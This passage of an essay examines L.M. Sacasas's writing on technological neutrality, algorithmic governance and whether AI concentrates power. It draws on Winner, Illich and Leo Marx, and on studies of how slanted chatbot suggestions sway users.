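American Affairs' *Algorithmic Governance and Political Legitimacy* reaches a similar conclusion. Liberals wanted rules to replace personal discretion because they expected those in power to abuse it, and people used to that ideal are readier to accept control that no one seems to be exercising. Such control also protects the powerful from popular pressure. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) locates the danger in software's obedience rather than in any pretence of neutrality. The American constitution relies on friction between human institutions to resist concentrated authority, even that of an elected leader. A clerk can object to an order or leak it to a newspaper, but software that carries out orders faithfully removes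 that check and increases the power of whoever gives them.

Sacasas calls his argument a "rambling contention", and it sketches several centuries without examining any case of rule by algorithm in detail. He also gives little credit to what impartial procedure has achieved. A defendant whom the judge dislikes has good reason to want a court that works a little like a machine. Sacasas is fairer on this point in another post on The Frailest Thing, about aviation safety. There he grants that rules can solve a great number of problems, and he criticizes people who can no longer imagine any other way of thinking. He illustrates the limits of rules with the locked cockpit door, which keeps hijackers out but also allowed a pilot to lock out a colleague and fly into a mountain, killing 150 people.

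### Neutrality and *The Myth of the Machine*

By 2020 Sacasas was criticising commentators who assumed that political structures would stay much the same if only Facebook removed fake news and Twitter banned Nazis. He thought digital media were changing the structures themselves (Sacasas, 2020). He developed the historical side of this argument in 2022 in *The Myth of the Machine*, an essay in The Convivial Society. Despite its title, the essay is not a commentary on Mumford. Sacasas uses "myth" to mean a pattern that shapes what people value, whether or not it is true. The pattern here is a machine's automatic and supposedly value-free operation.

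He finds it behind three modern hopes:

- Objective knowledge, which philosophers and scientists pursued from the seventeenth century.
- Impartial political and legal institutions, which liberals pursued from the eighteenth.
- Neutral technology that people could easily direct to the common good, a hope that became central in the nineteenth.

Sacasas doesn't think anyone fully achieved these things. It mattered that enough people found them believable, because they offered a way to live together without fighting over religion and the good life. He takes this point from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who traced the modern quest for certainty to the wars that followed the Reformation.

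Belief in objective knowledge weakened first, then belief in impartial institutions. Faith in technology lasted longest and helped make up for the other losses, since people could still point to better machines when social progress stalled. Once they began to distrust smartphones and social media, they lost that faith too. Sacasas adds that prosperity may have hidden the failure for a long time, as citizens became consumers and "made peace with the exchange". This is very close to Mumford's idea of a bribe, though Sacasas doesn't mention the bribe there.

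Sacasas sees AI as an attempt to rescue the old ideals. Modern institutions had used rules and procedures to try to make human judgement more like a machine's. Promoters of AI accept that people failed at this and propose to hand the judgement over to machines. They also replace the detached observer with large amounts of data, which they hope will reveal patterns no person could see. Sacasas expects this attempt to stall once people realise that AI systems aren't neutral either.

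That last step is doubtful. An insurer may keep using a biased model because it is cheap, or because customers find it harder to argue with than a clerk, even if nobody at the company believes it is neutral. Faith in machines may also have been weaker than the essay suggests. In the post on aviation safety, Sacasas discusses five experiments in which Wharton School researchers asked people to choose between a human forecaster and a statistical model. People often chose the human even when the model had made far fewer mistakes, especially if they had seen the model make some. If the public already distrusts such systems, the beliefs of the institutions that buy them may matter most.

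### Leo Marx's objection

The historian Leo Marx, whom Sacasas quotes in both the 2017 and the 2022 essays, thought this way of talking was dangerous because citizens who talk like this feel powerless and excuse themselves from deciding anything. In a 2010 essay he argued that the word "technology" came into general use because older terms such as "the mechanical arts" no longer fitted systems like the railways, which combined machines with companies, expert knowledge and trained workers. The word is so broad that people easily treat what it names as a thing with a will of its own, but Marx wrote that "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen". Saying that the cotton-picking machine drove black farm workers to the northern cities leaves out the landowners and the laws.

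Sacasas agrees with much of this in a series of posts on The Frailest Thing. It supports his criticism of what he calls the "Borg Complex", after the *Star Trek* villains who tell their victims that resistance is futile. He says people can refuse responsibility more easily if they can point to what technology supposedly wants. He was still recommending Marx years later. In *Shells and peripherals*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider thanks Sacasas for a footnote quoting the end of the essay at length, and worries that students who speak of technology as a god-like force leave less room for their own power.

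Marx thought the word "technology" misleads people, but Sacasas sides with Winner, who thought its confused use was a sign that language had fallen behind a real change. Sacasas says that technological systems are real and have real inertia, since their scale and complexity keep growing and almost never shrink. He compares the idea that only human use matters to the slogan that guns don't kill people. The comparison is a little unfair to Marx, who was less interested in individual users than in the owners and managers who make the important decisions.

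Technology can have inertia without machines having a will. The Hedgehog Review's *79 Theses on Technology* recalls a film about a hydrogen device test, in which the narrator asks the chief engineer whether he can stop the firing. He can, by pushing a button, but "a lot of work goes down the drain", so he won't unless it is absolutely essential. The engineer decides, as Marx would insist, but the device and the years of work behind it make stopping much harder to justify than going ahead.

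Marx's objection mostly doesn't apply to Winner's own cases. In discussing the tomato harvester, for example, Winner names the researchers and growers behind it as well as those who lost out. The objection applies much more strongly to the broader claim that no persons or groups rule, because anyone who accepts that claim has no reason to look for the people behind a technology.

### Determinism as surrender

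Sacasas rejects technological determinism, but he also finds the opposite view, that people simply choose what to do with their tools, inadequate. He places Marx closer to this opposite view and Ellul closer to determinism. Ellul called technology an end in itself and thought the officials who supposedly control it were technicians already dominated by it.

Ellul nevertheless denied being a determinist, and Sacasas discusses why in *Technology Will Not Save Us*. Ellul believed that ancient Greece and medieval Europe had kept technology subordinate to other purposes. He thought modern Europe lost that ability partly because individualism broke up the groups between a person and the wider society, leaving isolated people with few means of resistance. Sacasas concludes that determinism is "the product of cultural capitulation" rather than a necessary feature of technology. It works like a self-fulfilling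 prophecy because technology drives history once people stop trying to direct it.

This answers "What governs?" better than the extreme version does. A system's requirements can rule a society that has stopped judging them, but that society might recover. This answer also fits Winner's view of responsibility. He described modern people as sleepwalkers, but according to boundary 2 he still held that everyone who lives in a world remade by technology shares responsibility for it.

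But Sacasas also says, in *One Does Not Simply Add Ethics To Technology*, that modern technology weakens the communities that could direct it. If so, weak communities have less control over technology, which then weakens them further, making the surrender very hard to reverse. Marx would add that whole cultures don't sign contracts or set prices. A worker whose employer installs new software hasn't surrendered in the same sense as the manager who bought it, and saying that "society" surrendered can hide that difference just as the word "technology" does.

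## What does Sacasas say about AI, and does it show that AI concentrates power?

Sacasas has written much more about what AI does to the people who use it or live around it than about who controls it, though his definition of AI is broad enough to cover both. *Apocalyptic AI*, a 2023 newsletter, follows the scholar Kate Crawford, whose book *Atlas of AI* uses "machine learning" for the technical methods and "AI" for a "massive industrial formation that includes politics, labor, culture, and capital". Sacasas extends the term to the whole idea of AI as people deploy, debate, fear and celebrate it. In a footnote, he remarks that commentators used to talk about "Big Data", "Algorithms" and "Social Media", and that in some respects they have meant the same sorts of things all along.

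A definition this wide makes it harder to tell whether AI concentrates power. An industry that already includes capital and politics will contain concentrated power almost by definition, much as Mumford's authoritarian technics did. Finding concentrated power there doesn't show whether the software would concentrate power if other people owned it.

In the same newsletter, Sacasas calls AI apocalyptic in the original Greek sense of a revealing. He thinks AI reveals the end of modernity rather than causing it. Modern culture, in his account, combined a commitment to the individual person with a drive to overcome human limits, and the two are no longer compatible. He also describes this combination as a promise that individuals may pursue whatever they desire, inside an economy that has to predict and manage those desires. AI then looks, much as it did in his 2022 essay, like a last attempt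 to rescue old hopes, in this case hopes of scale, efficiency and control. Carrigan (2023), in *AI as modernity’s last stand*, was sceptical of this idea at first but kept coming back to it, especially as a way to understand stories about AI ending the human race.

An interpretation of a whole civilisation is hard to test against evidence, and it leaves little to be explained by any particular company's decisions. Sacasas does quote, without comment, the journalist Ezra Klein on AI researchers who think their work could cause a catastrophe and feel a responsibility to continue it.

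### A tool or an environment?

Sacasas discussed the neutral view of technology again on 22 June 2026, in a newsletter he describes as "mildly intemperate". *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (Sacasas, 2026) attacks the claim that AI is "just a tool" and that all will be well if people use it wisely.

Sacasas starts by distinguishing a tool, which a person can pick up and put down, from an environment, which surrounds people and changes them. He takes the contrast from the late work of Ivan Illich, who came to think that people had passed from an age of tools to an age of systems in the middle of the twentieth century, and that his own earlier books had missed this. Sacasas says that people can't stand outside a system the way they can stand over a tool. As far as Sacasas knows, Illich never worked out the distinction at length.

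If AI is an environment, careful use doesn't exempt anyone from its effects. Sacasas regards nearly twenty years of smartphones and social media as an experiment on a whole society, in which these products reshaped "even the most vigilant and virtuous user". He suspects that confidence in one's own care makes the effects worse. To explain why, he cites the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who compared the content of a medium to the meat a burglar brings to distract the watchdog. A woman who checks every sentence a chatbot gives her is attending to the content, while the chatbot may be changing her sense of what a good sentence sounds like.

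Sacasas wants people to train their perception "in an ascetical mode", because lessons in spotting a chatbot's mistakes would deal only with the content. He means something like Illich's disciplined recovery of the senses. Illich connected this discipline with friendship, which he thought modern technique obstructs. Sacasas doesn't say what exercises the training would involve.

### The evidence about careful users

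He supports the claim about careful users with two anecdotes, and admits that the first is anecdotal. A reader at a company of 600,000 people told him that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. A computer scientist told him over lunch that he felt his own judgement shifting and saw harm to his junior colleagues. Both may be right, but neither compared these workers with similar people who had no AI.

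Sacasas also points to two studies he found through Charley Johnson, who writes the newsletter Untangled. In *AI Can Change Your Mind Without You Noticing*, Charley Johnson uses them to answer Steven Johnson, a co-founder of Google's NotebookLM, who recommends showing a model a draft and asking what is missing.

For one of the studies, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and their colleagues had more than 2,500 people write short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI system that offered to finish their sentences and that the researchers had slanted towards one side. Science News reported in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that people who saw the slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, including people who had accepted none of the suggestions.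 About three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and a warning did not prevent the shift in their views.

This is good evidence that people's opinions can shift without their noticing, but it fits McLuhan's theory less well. Charley Johnson concludes that "the medium is doing the work, not the information", but the participants moved towards the side the researchers had picked, so the information at least set the direction. The study is therefore more relevant to power than Sacasas's use of it suggests, because whoever sets the slant of a popular model could slightly shift the opinions of a great many people. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election, though the study measured opinions rather than votes.

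In the other study, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave tested reasoning by giving 1,372 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers had secretly set it to give either the right answer or the tempting one, at random. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. People with it got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They were also more confident than people who worked alone, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

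Charley Johnson cites the more striking finding that, across all the experiments, people who consulted the chatbot went along with 73 per cent of its wrong answers. This figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone were wrong more than half the time, and some of those who "went along" would have made the same mistake unaided. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a safer measure of the harm, though it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot.

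Both studies support Sacasas's suspicion that people overrate their own independence. But he also says that care and intention are "beside the point", and Shaw and Nave found otherwise. When they paid people for right answers and told them at once whether each answer was correct, people adopted less of the wrong advice, though still 57.9 per cent of it. People who enjoy effortful thinking and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test also resisted wrong advice better. Neither result shows how months of use would change a person, which is what Sacasas's claim about an environment concerns.

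### What could training do?

One reader commented that the essay undermines its own remedy, discipline. If these products misshape even disciplined people, discipline does not protect them. If discipline does help, it looks much like learning to use AI wisely, which is the idea Sacasas wants people to give up.

A footnote in the essay suggests an answer. Pascal thought the Stoics wrongly assumed that people can always do what they can do once. Sacasas thinks critics make the same mistake when they recommend constant care around machines designed to wear it down. An ascetic rule is less demanding, because the person decides only once. Someone who fasts every Friday doesn't have to decide each week whether to eat lunch. Naaman follows such a rule by turning to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Rules like this may well work better than constant care. But anyone who can keep one can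 put AI down for a while, so for them AI meets Sacasas's definition of a tool.

Three weeks earlier, in *Do Not Resign From Life* (2 June), he had agreed with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson that AI "is not unitary, and it does not act". She describes it as a set of software techniques and services, and thinks it meaningless to discuss what AI will do. This also creates a difficulty for him, because a program that looks for tumours on a scan has little in common with a chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager company, and it isn't obvious why both should belong to one environment. Sacasas gets round this by looking at patterns in how companies market AI and press it on the public.

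This approach better explains how AI can surround people who don't use it. Sacasas's working thesis is that "the arc of AI bends toward demoralization". He cites Clay Shirky, a vice-provost at New York University, who found professors and students there increasingly sad about AI. He also quotes Marc Watkins, who describes students seeing advertisements for AI, watching their classmates use it for homework and wondering what the point of their own skills is. Students who don't use chatbots can face that question too.

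Sacasas answers that people have attached too much importance to being unique. Aeroplanes fly faster than a swallow-tailed kite, but the bird has no reason to stop flying, since it never flew to prove that it was special. Likewise, people should keep thinking, writing and judging because these activities make them happy. This is a good reply to someone who has become discouraged. It is less useful to a translator who enjoys her work as much as ever but whose clients have stopped paying for it. Sacasas acknowledges economic harm but says he is mostly concerned with psychological and social harm for now.

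### What he says about power

Near the end of that essay, Sacasas writes that the machine cannot make people yield their ground. He grants that other people can turn the machine against them, but he calls this "a different problem" and does not pursue it further.

He had taken up part of that problem the year before, in *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*. The title alludes to Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's account of how the news media manufacture consent. Sacasas finds it curious that some of the people who call AI inevitable seem "bent on exerting their power and wealth" to impose it, which they would hardly need to do if they were right. He observes that the universities requiring AI stand to receive substantial funding from companies such as OpenAI and Google. Other firms slip AI into search results, or into software updates with functions nobody asked for. In *Do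 Not Resign From Life* he adds an example from the *New Yorker*, about a sixth-grade girl whose school laptop shows an offer of writing help whenever she starts an essay, and then another when she dismisses the first.

Sacasas thinks this strategy hides who is responsible, especially the people with the most influence over the economy. He quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who called the myth of inevitability a tranquilliser of the conscience and insisted that "in fact there are actors". In *The inevitability fetish*, jodi7768 quotes an older line from The Convivial Society, which says that stories of inevitability give technology companies "convenient cover". jodi7768 argues that the companies also need these stories to raise money.

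This is Sacasas's most political argument about AI, and it brings back the people whom the question "What governs?" can leave out. But the behaviour he finds curious has an ordinary explanation. An executive can sincerely believe that AI is coming whatever anyone does, and still spend heavily so that her own firm will be the one selling it. Sacasas partly concedes this when he mentions the logic of an arms race. His examples also show people using power they already have to spread AI, which is different from gaining more. Evidence that AI concentrates power would have to show that spreading AI lets these companies do things they couldn't do before, such as raise prices for a university that can no longer leave.

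Sacasas passes over a similar question in *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, which discusses Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica humanitas*. Leo denies that technology is neutral because, he says, it acquires the traits of the people who "devise, finance, regulate and use it". Sacasas admires much of the encyclical but thinks this argument fails. He quotes with approval his friend Antón Barba-Kay, who says that Leo's view is exactly what people mean when they call technology neutral, since it makes everything depend on choosing well. To Barba-Kay, calling AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance is like recommending that people snort cocaine "with a pinch of salt".

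The objection works for "use", which is all that matters on the neutral view, but not for "devise" and "finance". Leo's sentence implies that a product reflects the priorities of its designers and investors, which is close to Winner's first group of cases, such as the tomato harvester. Sacasas doesn't make this connection. He treats Leo's sentence as another version of neutrality, and so sets aside its most useful suggestion, which is to ask who pays for and designs AI.

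Sacasas's most recent remark on ownership is a quotation from *Tools for Conviviality* (Illich, 1973), which he posted in a Substack note on 5 September (Sacasas, 2026). Illich argues that the growth of mass production can destroy a society, for instance by isolating people or by forcing change too fast for law and custom to guide. Once production grows that far, he argues, it no longer matters whether individuals, corporations or the state own an enterprise, because no form of management can make the destruction serve a social purpose. Sacasas added no comment and the passage doesn't mention AI, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks about AI companies.

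If the passage does apply to them, nationalising a harmful AI company would leave the harm in place. But Illich says this only about enterprises that have passed the threshold. Ownership may matter a lot before then, and even afterwards somebody needs the authority to shut the enterprise down.

### Does AI require concentrated control?

Sacasas doesn't apply Winner's test to AI, but the test suits the question he leaves open. AI might require concentrated control, as the atom bomb does. It might work without such control but suit it well, as the railways perhaps do. Or a few companies might just happen to control it now. The answer differs between building a leading model and running one.

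The best reason to think that AI tends to concentrate power is the cost of building it. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them, and very few organisations can pay for all that. The cost keeps most people out, as it did with the tomato harvester, even though no rule excludes them.

The cost supports only Winner's weaker claim, that building the best models is strongly compatible with control by a few very rich organisations. It doesn't show that leading AI *requires* concentrated ownership, because a large group of universities could in principle own something this expensive together and share the decisions about it.

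Running a model takes far fewer resources than training one. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others can download, adapt and run the model on their own computers. The best of these models have tended to trail the best closed ones.

A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't have to ask the developer before each use, and the developer can't switch the model off. This would be impossible if AI, like the bomb, needed a central controller to operate.

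How much the lag matters depends on the job. A travel company loses little by using an older model to sort its customers' messages, but a bank could lose a lot by using one if its attackers have the newest. Companies that download models still depend on somebody rich enough to train them, who may decide not to publish the next one.

A government could reduce the number of AI suppliers available to its companies by banning foreign downloadable models on security grounds, or increase it by funding open models of its own. Winner would expect either policy to become harder to reverse as companies built their systems around it.

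Even if every company ran its own model, power could become more concentrated inside each company. Suppose a delivery firm downloads a model and uses it to set its couriers' pay, rate their work and answer their complaints. The firm gains power over the couriers, though no AI developer does, and the couriers lose the dispatcher they used to argue with. But the firm could also use the same software under a union contract that let the couriers see their ratings and appeal to a person.
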